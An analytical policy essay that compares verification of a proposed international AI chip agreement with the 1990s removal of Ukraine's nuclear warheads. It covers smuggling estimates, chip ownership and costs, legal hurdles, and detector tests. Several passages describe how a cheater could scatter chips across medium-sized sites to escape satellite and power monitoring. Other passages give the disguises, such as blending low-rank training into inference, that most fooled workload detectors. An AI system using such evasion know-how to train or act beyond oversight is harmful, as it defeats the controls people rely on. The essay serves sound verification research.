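Smuggling gives some evidence of how many chips evade controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, with roughly 3 percent of the world's computing capacity and a third of China's.

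Other estimates are lower or cover shorter periods, and they are just as uncertain. A working paper by Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), an announcement by their think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s is likely. More recently, Epoch AI compared two countries' trade records and found a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

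The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have yet to rule on the cases involving most of them. Epoch AI estimated that the known cases could account for anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the total.

The share of chips that treaty inspectors would miss could be lower or higher than these smuggling figures. A smuggled chip may now be in a large data center visible by satellite, and its owner might declare it if China joined an agreement. But export controls give only buyers in certain countries a reason to conceal their chips, while a worldwide agreement would give a reason to anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model.

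### If one percent went missing

In December 1991, Cheney warned about losing one percent of the Soviet stockpile. As an illustration, one percent of the roughly 3,400 strategic warheads in the three republics would be about 34, and one percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000. Missing chips differ from missing warheads because what the chips can do depends on whether they are together.

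An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The draft's limit on training is 10²⁴ FLOP.

- All 200,000 chips in one network perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. They reach the limit in 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.
- A set of 16 chips performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It reaches the limit in 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years.

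The missing chips could be split into 12,500 sets of 16. In 83 minutes, the sets together would perform as many operations as the single network, but they would produce 12,500 models that had barely begun training. After two years, all 12,500 models would have reached the limit, and none would have exceeded it.

Eighty-three minutes is the cheater's best case. A real run would probably take hours or days, because it is hard to keep 200,000 chips busy on such a small job. But a cheater with that many chips would have no reason to stop at the limit. In a month the network could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 500 times what the draft allows.

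To use the chips this way, the cheater would have to gather them at one site, where others could see them. The chips alone would draw 140 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps twice that. The cheater could easily hide the chips by scattering them, but they would then be slow. This trade-off is the main reason an agreement on chips might survive some counting errors.

Medium-sized sites are the weak spot. If the cheater used 200 sites with 1,000 chips each, each site could reach the limit in 12 days. Satellites would be only somewhat useful for finding these sites, and power monitoring wouldn't help. If the cheater used 2,000 sites with 100 chips each, each site would need about four months, but neither method would detect it. This helps explain why MIRI's threshold is as low as 16 chips.

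A government could also keep its chips scattered until it was ready to break the agreement and then bring them together. Installing them would take time, but perhaps not much. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get new hardware running, and that by the end of that year it needed only weeks. The government would still need a building with enough electricity, and others might spot the building before the chips were running. The two-year figure also assumes that each small set works alone. If developers learn to train one model efficiently across thousands of distant sites, scattering the chips will offer less protection.

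By contrast, each of the 34 warheads would be a complete weapon wherever it was, leaving aside whether its holder could set it off, and bringing them together would not make any of them more powerful. The transfer had to account for every warhead because even one missing would have been an emergency. A chip agreement could tolerate many missing chips as long as they stayed apart, since a single H100 would need 32 years to reach the draft's limit.

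### Most of the capacity is in a few places

Scher and colleagues argue that the large totals make chips seem harder to count than they are, because most of the capacity is in a small number of very large sites. They used a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and assumed that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few large items make up most of the total. On that assumption, governments could register most of the world's chips quickly, even though registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

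At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus in Indiana had around 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the two data centers of the AI company xAI in Memphis had about 550,000 together. These three sites held about 5 percent of all the capacity ever sold. The size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which is slightly faster than new capacity is growing worldwide. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world total.

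Outsiders can already learn a good deal about such sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI, which has no inspection rights, published an analysis estimating that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in the world.

The reply is convincing about capacity, since inspectors who covered only the biggest sites would be watching most of the computing power that anyone could use to train a leading model today. It is less convincing about the chips outside those sites. If large sites held 95 percent of the 20 million, a guess for the sake of argument, the other 5 percent would still be a million H100-equivalents, five times the number in the example above. Most of those chips would belong to laboratories and small companies with no wish to pool them, so they would matter mainly if a government or a rich organization quietly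 collected them. Scher and colleagues believe that large secret government data centers probably do not exist yet, but warn that this may change as governments come to see AI as strategically important.

### A threshold that moves

The reply also weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower their threshold at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and about 0.6 after three, when a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

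Hardware improvements add to the problem. The performance of a single chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. Because the computing needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the number of up-to-date chips required drops almost fivefold a year.

Older chips do not become harmless either. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop training leading models on a chip about four years after its release. The computing needed for a given capability falls about seventyfold in that time, at the threefold rate. An H100 retired from a large data center could therefore give its next owner much more capability than it gave its first. If many old chips move from large sites to small ones, the stock will spread out just as smaller clusters begin to matter.

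The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump like that could make a threshold outdated with little warning. This is why their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, a measure they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and the appendix lists no useful method of detecting a single chip.

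A warhead that officials counted in 1992 was still one warhead in 1996. If anything, it was less reliable, as Ukraine found with the two defective ones it sent to Russia for repair. No discovery in those years could have made a weapon out of a tenth of a warhead, so the negotiators could decide once what to count and then work through the list. With chips, somebody has to keep revising what counts, because new discoveries could make a smaller number of them dangerous. The MIRI draft gives that job to the Coalition Technical Body, and the council of leading states that governs the agreement can veto its changes.

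## What the items are worth and who owns them

Most of the chips above any threshold negotiators might set belong to companies that bought them to make money. The Soviet warheads earned nothing and cost money to guard and maintain. To Ukraine, they were worth whatever other governments would give to have them removed, plus the value of the uranium inside them.

### An arsenal that cost money to keep

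In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), a former American ambassador to Ukraine, calls the nuclear arsenal Ukraine inherited a "wasting asset". Shortly after independence, officials from Ukraine's foreign and defense ministries spent a day with senior officers of the rocket army stationed there, discussing what it would take to keep a nuclear force. The officers said the warheads needed delicate handling and would last no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine would have to produce tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion but decays over time. It had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be sure the weapons would work. Filling these gaps would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and many of the warheads and missiles would have worn out by the end of the 1990s anyway.

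The government never mentioned this review in public, perhaps because doing so would have weakened Ukraine's position in the negotiations. As long as Washington and Moscow badly wanted the warheads gone, Ukraine could ask for security assurances, payment for the uranium and help with the cost of scrapping missiles and silos. Pifer thinks the Americans may have enabled Ukraine to ask for more by talking to it about little else in 1992 and 1993.

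Russia and Ukraine also disagreed about who owned the weapons. Russia insisted that the warheads were not Ukraine's, but it came to accept that the missiles and bombers were, which left Ukraine with the cost of eliminating them. Ukraine's parliament claimed the warheads too, arguing that Ukraine was a successor to the Soviet Union. Russian diplomats replied that a country that owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. American officials mostly avoided the question, but they held that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium in the warheads, whoever owned the weapons. This allowed Ukraine to accept payment without settling who owned the warheads.

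### Paying for the uranium

Highly enriched uranium from a warhead can be diluted into fuel for power stations, and Ukraine's power stations needed fuel. The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) set the opening terms. Ukraine would send Russia the first 200 or more warheads within ten months, and Russia would supply fuel assemblies containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. The United States would advance Russia $60 million, because Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money and had to start making the fuel immediately. For the remaining strategic warheads, Russia would supply fuel equivalent to the uranium they contained, minus the cost of converting it and making the fuel rods. Warheads and fuel would move at the same time, so neither side had to hand over everything before being paid.

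Ukraine also wanted payment for the tactical warheads, which had left the country in 1992. Russia refused to supply fuel in return for those but agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debt for natural gas. It made the promise in a private letter because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. The concession probably cost Russia less than that, because Ukraine's economy was collapsing and Russia was unlikely to collect the debt. In May 1996, a disagreement over the write-off nearly stopped the last warhead shipments.

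The American advance came out of a much larger deal. The two governments signed the *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* in February 1993, planning to turn about 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Russia would convert at least 10 tons a year for five years and at least 30 tons a year after that. The agreement left the price to later contracts.

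The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the American government then owned, agreed to pay Russia $82.10 per separative work unit, a measure of the effort that goes into enriching uranium (Timbie 2004, *Energy from Bombs*). The 500 tons represented 92 million units, or about $7.5 billion. Russia was also due payment for the natural uranium in the fuel, which made up about a third of the fuel's value. Washington held back the contract until Ukraine's claim was settled, and USEC signed it on the day of the Trilateral Statement. Timbie, a State Department official who took part in the negotiations, puts the total advance for Ukraine's fuel at $160 million, so more money presumably followed the first $60 million.

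Published totals for the purchase run from $8 billion to $17 billion, mainly because they count different things. The $8 billion figure, in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013), covers USEC's purchases, which were mostly payments for enrichment. In 1999 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, expected Russia to receive about $12 billion. After the last payment, the Russian seller counted more than $13 billion in foreign currency, according to Interfax's *USEC makes final payment under HEU-LEU agreement with Russia* (2014). The US energy secretary put Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2013). That figure may include the natural uranium Russia took as part of its payment.

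By Timbie's figures, Russia earned about $700 million in a typical year from 915 tons of diluted uranium. At that rate, the first 100 tons for Ukraine were worth about $77 million, or roughly $380,000 for each of the 200 warheads.

### What the chips cost and earn

Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, and without adjusting for inflation, the uranium in one warhead was worth about as much as twelve H100s, few enough that their owner would not have to declare them under Article V.

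At the same price, replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost 20 million × $31,250 = $625 billion. That estimate is too high because newer chips provide more computing for the money. In March 2024, when Nvidia announced the generation that includes the B200, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent would cost $12,000 to $16,000, and replacing the whole stock would cost $240 billion to $320 billion.

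Both estimates are for the stock at the end of 2025. If it has since grown to about 50 million, as the growth rate suggests, replacing it at the lower prices would cost $600 billion to $800 billion. Prices can also rise. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's 2026 budget to more expensive memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Replacing the stock would cost on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting buildings and power equipment.

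Spending on new data centers is of the same order. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Together they plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
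| Google | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion |

Some of this money goes to warehouses, ordinary servers and other things unrelated to AI. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, forecast that roughly three quarters of capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would go to AI. Even so, the four companies now invest as much in about a week as Russia earned from its weapons uranium in twenty years.

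According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, owners make this money back by renting chips to other companies, using them to develop their own models, and running AI inside products such as search engines and advertising systems. For example, an H100 rented out all year at $2 an hour would bring in $17,520, more than half its purchase price, before electricity and other costs.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate does not cover every owner, and it credits each chip to the company that appears to control it, though others may also have a legal claim. Developers or outside investors own some data centers jointly with a technology company, and others serve as collateral for loans. An order to move chips could therefore affect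 lenders as well as technology companies.

The companies that train the best-known models often own few chips. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used from cloud companies. If a treaty let owners keep their chips but banned large training runs, the cloud companies could look for other customers, but the AI developers could no longer do the training they had rented the chips for.

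### Who loses from delay

Ukraine lost little by delaying the handover of its warheads. They were aging, but they earned nothing while they stayed in place, and waiting another year might bring better terms. Chip owners can delay with as little loss only while their chips keep running, because a chip that is switched off loses value without earning anything.

Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. An H100 bought for $31,250 and written off evenly over five loses $6,250 of its value a year, or about $17 a day. On the same schedule, the whole stock would lose about $340 million a day at the high estimate of $625 billion. Switching off every chip for the 120 days that Article V allows would therefore waste about $41 billion, or $16 billion to $21 billion at the lower prices.

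Article V does not require that, since the large data centers would keep running. The cost would fall on smaller owners whose chips had to move. A company that had paid $3.1 million for 100 H100s would lose about $24,000 to depreciation if a move left them idle for two weeks. If the chips sat in crates for a year because nobody had built space for them, the company would lose a fifth of what it had paid. Governments would therefore have good reason to prepare the new buildings before telling owners to unplug their chips.

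If the chips kept running during a legal dispute, their owners would also have good reason to prolong it, as Ukraine prolonged its negotiations.

### Does their value make consolidation infeasible?

One objection is that no government would make its richest companies give up assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The history of the uranium purchase supports this objection, even though the purchase was much smaller. American uranium producers and enrichment workers had filed a trade complaint against cheap Soviet uranium in 1991. In June 1992 the US Commerce Department responded by demanding a deposit of 116 percent of the value of imports, which effectively stopped them. The US uranium mining industry had fewer than 1,200 workers and met less than a tenth of American demand. Yet the US and Russian governments didn't find a way to pay Russia for all the uranium it delivered until 1999.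 By the end of that year, deliveries were about 19 tons behind schedule, partly because Russia was unhappy with its earnings, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

Timbie attributes the trouble to costs that fell on a few companies and workers, who could turn to trade law and their representatives in Congress, while the benefit of having less weapons uranium in the world was shared by everyone. A chip agreement would have the same problem, and the companies bearing the costs would be far richer.

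Under Article V, owners would keep title to their chips and could still use them, remotely if necessary, contrary to the objection's assumption that they would have to give them up. Their losses would depend mostly on which uses the agreement banned. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, so most cloud services, search features and advertising systems could continue.

Nobody outside the companies knows how large the loss would be. Epoch AI cannot tell whether the largest chip owners use more of their computing for cloud customers, their own laboratories or their products. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, 20 million H100-equivalents would bring in about $350 billion a year. If the owners found no other work for the chips, they would lose $35 billion a year if forbidden training had taken up a tenth of the chips' time, and $175 billion if it had taken up half.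 They could probably rent out some of the freed chips, but renting out so many at once would push rents down.

The loss to investors could be larger than the loss of rent. Companies are spending over $700 billion this year partly because they expect better models to bring in more customers. A ban on better models would prevent that growth even if every existing chip stayed busy. Some companies have also borrowed heavily to build. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets but consider the alternative much worse.

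They also say the cost would rise steeply if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research. The agreement would then have to control running models as well as training them, and owners would lose some of the business that the current draft doesn't restrict. Models already do a growing share of AI research, so a later agreement may have to ban more, and cost owners more, than one reached now.

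The chips' value is a strong argument against confiscating them and a weaker one against inspecting them in place. Ukraine's warheads are of little help as a precedent here, because Ukraine had no profitable use of them to protect.

### Laws that could bind private owners

The governments that negotiated over the warheads did not have to deal with private owners. A chip treaty would bind governments, and each would then need laws to bind the companies on its territory. American law matters most because the five companies have a 71 percent share, although their data centers abroad must also obey local law.

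The closest American model is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The convention applies to ordinary chemical companies as well as armies, because some industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The act makes it a crime for private persons to make or possess chemical weapons. It also requires companies that handle certain chemicals to report on them and gives international inspectors access to their plants.

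If an owner refuses to let inspectors in, the government needs a warrant. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating. The same rule could hamper a search for hidden chips, because a foreign government's suspicion may not convince an American judge. The act also allows owners to sue the US government for compensation if international inspectors take their property.

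The American chemical industry's main trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because companies in countries that did not join stood to lose trade with member countries. Chip owners might cooperate for a similar reason if only monitored data centers could buy new chips.

Even so, Article V would require more than the act does. Chemical inspectors visit a plant and leave, whereas Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first. The act also does not make companies move lawful equipment into someone else's building. The Supreme Court has read the act narrowly, holding in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that it did not cover a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's doorknob, car and mailbox. Congress would be wise to specify which chips and uses a new law covered.

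The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The government often owes nothing when it only restricts what owners may do with their property. In 1943, for example, it took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court held that the government owed a mine's owner compensation. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed those owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

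A ban on large training runs looks more like the order to the gold mines. Courts would probably apply the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. The government would have a good chance of winning, but a smaller one if the ban left the chips with no profitable use.

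Forcing owners to hand their chips to another custodian looks more like the seizure of the coal mines. Letting owners keep a financial interest might not change that. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to give up part of their crop but kept a claim to some of the proceeds, and the Court still held that the government had to pay for the raisins. Stationing inspectors permanently in data centers could also be a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking, but it made an exception for many ordinary government inspections. No court has decided whether that exception would cover an international team stationed in a data center, and none has applied any of these rules to a treaty affecting so much private computing equipment.

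The government could avoid some of these disputes by buying chips. Congress authorized purchases on the necessary scale in 2008, when it approved $700 billion for troubled financial assets, but there would be little reason to buy chips that inspectors could monitor in place. If 5 percent of the 2025 stock stood outside large sites, as in the earlier example, buying all of those chips would cost at most about $31 billion. The four companies invest that much in two weeks. If the government paid a flat price per chip, owners would sell it their weakest chips first, so it would do better to pay for computing capacity. It might also have to raise its offer over time, because chips outside the monitoring system would become scarcer and more valuable to anyone planning to cheat.

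Paying to keep chips in storage would be less attractive than it was for uranium. In 1999 the United States bought 10,500 tons of natural uranium from Russia for $325 million, added 11,500 tons of its own, and agreed to keep it all off the market for ten years. Uranium is still useful after ten years in storage, but a chip would lose nearly all its commercial value in that time, so owners would probably want almost the full purchase price to store one that long.

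Governments could also contract with private companies, but USEC's later history suggests how much such contracts depend on competition. Before privatizing the company in 1998, Washington reserved the right to bring in other firms to buy the Russian uranium. The next year, market prices fell while USEC's payments to Russia stayed fixed, and the company asked the government for compensation. USEC dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements. A government could not make the same threat to the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity, because no other firms could quickly take over all their data centers.

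## Whether harmless and dangerous uses can be told apart

A nuclear warhead has one use, so once officials knew that a warhead had left Ukraine for a Russian depot, they knew most of what they needed to know about it. They would learn much less from the location of an AI chip, because the same chip can be used to read hospital scans in the morning and to train a banned model at night, without being moved or altered.

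The uranium inside the warheads did have a peaceful use, as reactor fuel, and the conversion was hard to reverse.

### How dilution works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90 percent. To get from one to the other, Russian plants cut the warhead metal into shavings, turned it into a gas, and mixed the gas with a much larger quantity of uranium at about 1.5 percent. In a typical year of the sale to the United States, 30 tons of weapons uranium went into 915 tons of fuel material. If the weapons uranium was 90 percent uranium-235, the mixture came out at

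(30 × 90% + 885 × 1.5%) ÷ 915 = 4.4%.

Nobody can make a bomb from uranium that is only 4.4 percent uranium-235, because the uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons that an explosion needs. Separating the two isotopes again is much harder than mixing them. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit a weight difference of about 1 percent. It spins the uranium, as a gas, through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the concentration of uranium-235.

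Diluted uranium can be enriched again, and enriching reactor fuel to 90 percent takes roughly a fifth of the work needed to enrich natural uranium to that level. But all the Soviet enrichment plants were in Russia. Ukraine, which accepted fuel as payment, could burn it in its power stations but had no plant to enrich it back into weapons material.

### Looking for an equivalent

A comparable treatment for chips would let the hospital use them but prevent anyone from training a large model on them. To undo it, an owner would need something as conspicuous as an enrichment plant.

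Destroying a chip is permanent, but it also takes the chip away from harmless users such as hospitals. Switching the chip off deprives them of it too, and is easy to reverse. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still treat switching off as the fallback when inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing. They point out that once the chips are in one building, someone can cut the power to all of them from a single point.

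Limits on networking are more like dilution. Unlike the chips in a large training run, separate groups of chips running a finished model can serve different users without exchanging data. A treaty could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. Koopmanschap and Barten found such restrictions in five of the eight proposals they compared.

An owner could undo limits on connection speed between chips with cables and network switches, which any large office building has. Better training methods could also make the limits useless. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, slow connections will no longer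 do much to prevent the training of large models.

Engineers could also build the restriction into the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with up to 10,000 security circuits spread across each chip. Each circuit would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. They would give the chip an allowance of computing that shrinks as it works. But an allowance only limits how much computing a chip does, and a hospital may need as much as a forbidden training run. To tell the two apart, the chip would also have to identify what kind of job it was running.

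Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Chips already sold would lack the feature, and replacing them all would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that security features built into chips have a mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

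Dilution has no good equivalent for chips yet, so an agreement that lets people keep using their chips has to include some way of checking what they are being used for.

### The civil–military line

Some critics doubt that anyone could say what inspectors should look for. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use and that AI has none. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). The United States has agreements based on this distinction with nearly 50 countries, which receive nuclear fuel and promise not to enrich uranium.

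AI models have no separate step that sets dangerous uses apart from harmless ones. A system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes marketing emails could write disinformation. Klyman and Piliero add that companies build nearly all the leading models. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero would rather have governments agree on how to behave, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. They would also require companies to assess the risks of their most advanced systems before release.

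Civilian nuclear programs use some of the same materials and equipment as weapons programs. France has reprocessed fuel for its power stations for decades, and some research reactors and naval ships run on uranium that could be used in a bomb. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material, which is why the IAEA inspects such plants. Inspectors can physically measure the difference between uranium enriched to 4 percent and uranium enriched to 90 percent. With AI chips, however, a request for a drug molecule and a request for a poison can run on the same hardware with the same model and draw the same power.

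In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj compares chips with uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has endless uses, but a government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use electricity, because the controls stop at the power station. Chips are themselves the general-purpose technology, so controlling their use means looking into the affairs of everyone who uses them. The blogger, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to single out only the excessively risky uses while leaving the rest private, and concluded that there was probably none. The blogger accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, but has a larger fear that whoever ran a worldwide system of chip control could use it to hold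 on to power.

### A line at training scale

People usually reply that an agreement can restrict the training of very large models whatever the purpose, so it does not have to sort good purposes from bad ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a company from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, even for cancer research, but it would not cover a fraudster's use of an existing model to write phishing emails.

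That leaves most people alone, because training on this scale takes many specialized chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending a similar plan, points out that such rules mainly concern chips very different from those in phones and laptops. Its author's starting guess is that the AI chip business would go from about as annoying to work in as the average American industry to more annoying than 95 percent of them, with little effect on anyone's freedom.

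The reply answers much of thedavidsj's objection as long as the threshold stays high. If better algorithms lower it, the objection will become stronger again. Klyman and Piliero's examples are harder to answer because they involve people misusing models that already exist. A limit on training could keep people from building more dangerous models, but it would not affect existing ones. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments might control who can build the most advanced models.

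Because the rule draws the line at training, it will also forbid some valuable work. Diluted uranium still powered homes, but a model that nobody is allowed to train can't help cure disease. Someone who thinks superintelligence is less dangerous than Scher and colleagues do could reasonably find the rule too broad.

### What inspectors would check

Suppose a data center with 100,000 H100s declares that it only runs existing models. Baker and colleagues break checking such a declaration into parts.

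1. The operator records every large job, including the code, the data, the model and the chips involved. The record stays encrypted.
2. Inspectors confirm that the jobs really ran as described. They choose random segments, run them again on computers they trust, and compare the results.
3. They check that the jobs were allowed. For a training run, they would add up the operations and compare the total with the limit.
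4. They look for anything the operator left out. If the declared jobs took longer than they should have, or the chips drew more power than those jobs needed, the chips may have been doing something else as well.

Inspectors also have to search for undeclared sites, since they learn nothing about one building by checking another, however perfectly. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will choose the weakest part of the verification system, so the system is only about as good as that part.

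Baker and colleagues' methods aim to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Methods that work well enough for Baker and colleagues' purpose could therefore still miss runs that the MIRI draft forbids.

The fourth check depends on physical differences between training a model and running one. A model answers a question by making a forward pass, in which data flows through its internal numbers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each number should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the numbers. The speed of this update depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026),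 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training was easiest to recognize by this dip.

In a large training run, the chips all compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. A building full of chips used to answer questions doesn't show this pattern, because requests arrive at random.

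Reinforcement learning, a common form of training, may be harder to spot. The model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is the same work as running a model for customers, and it can take up most of the computing. The experiments described below mostly used other kinds of training.

### Keeping the work secret

Companies will not let foreign inspectors read their models' weights, and armies will not show them their data. Warhead inspectors under New START had a similar problem, so they counted warheads beneath soft covers. Chip inspectors would need a way to check a calculation without seeing the weights or data.

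Some checks need very little information. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out that a model produces almost the same chip activity when it answers questions about sports as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore record the pattern while the model answered harmless questions, and later look for it while the model answered secret ones.

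Running a job again is more demanding, because somebody's computer needs access to the real code and data. Harack and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. A commitment doesn't reveal the file, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The data center would issue commitments as the work went on. Later the operator would send the encrypted files to a second data center that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the tests, and release only the result.

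Some AI chips already have features for confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could break the current versions.

### What the tests have found

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues judged that, as of July 2025, governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices placed beside the AI chips, instead of inside them, could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the scale of the job, because accurate checks might require a sensor on every chip, and therefore millions of sensors.

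Researchers began testing parts of such a system in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors that Nvidia builds into its chips, which measure power, temperature and memory use, among other things, but reveal nothing about the data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then alternated for five rounds between finding ways to disguise training and improving their detector. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own probe around the power cable of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, so that they would not have to trust the chip's readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to an entire data center. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a single H200 and trained a detector only on the declared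 work, so that it would flag anything else.

| Test | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48% to 88% of training caught; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | at least 96% of training caught in five minutes | as little as 27% caught in five minutes; at least 87% over a day |
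| Kimpson | all training caught | all 188 hidden episodes caught |

In the tests by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary use of a model with brief periods of low-rank adaptation, a form of training that takes little computation and updates a small set of added numbers. Kimpson's recordings did not include this disguise, so his perfect score is not directly comparable with their scores.

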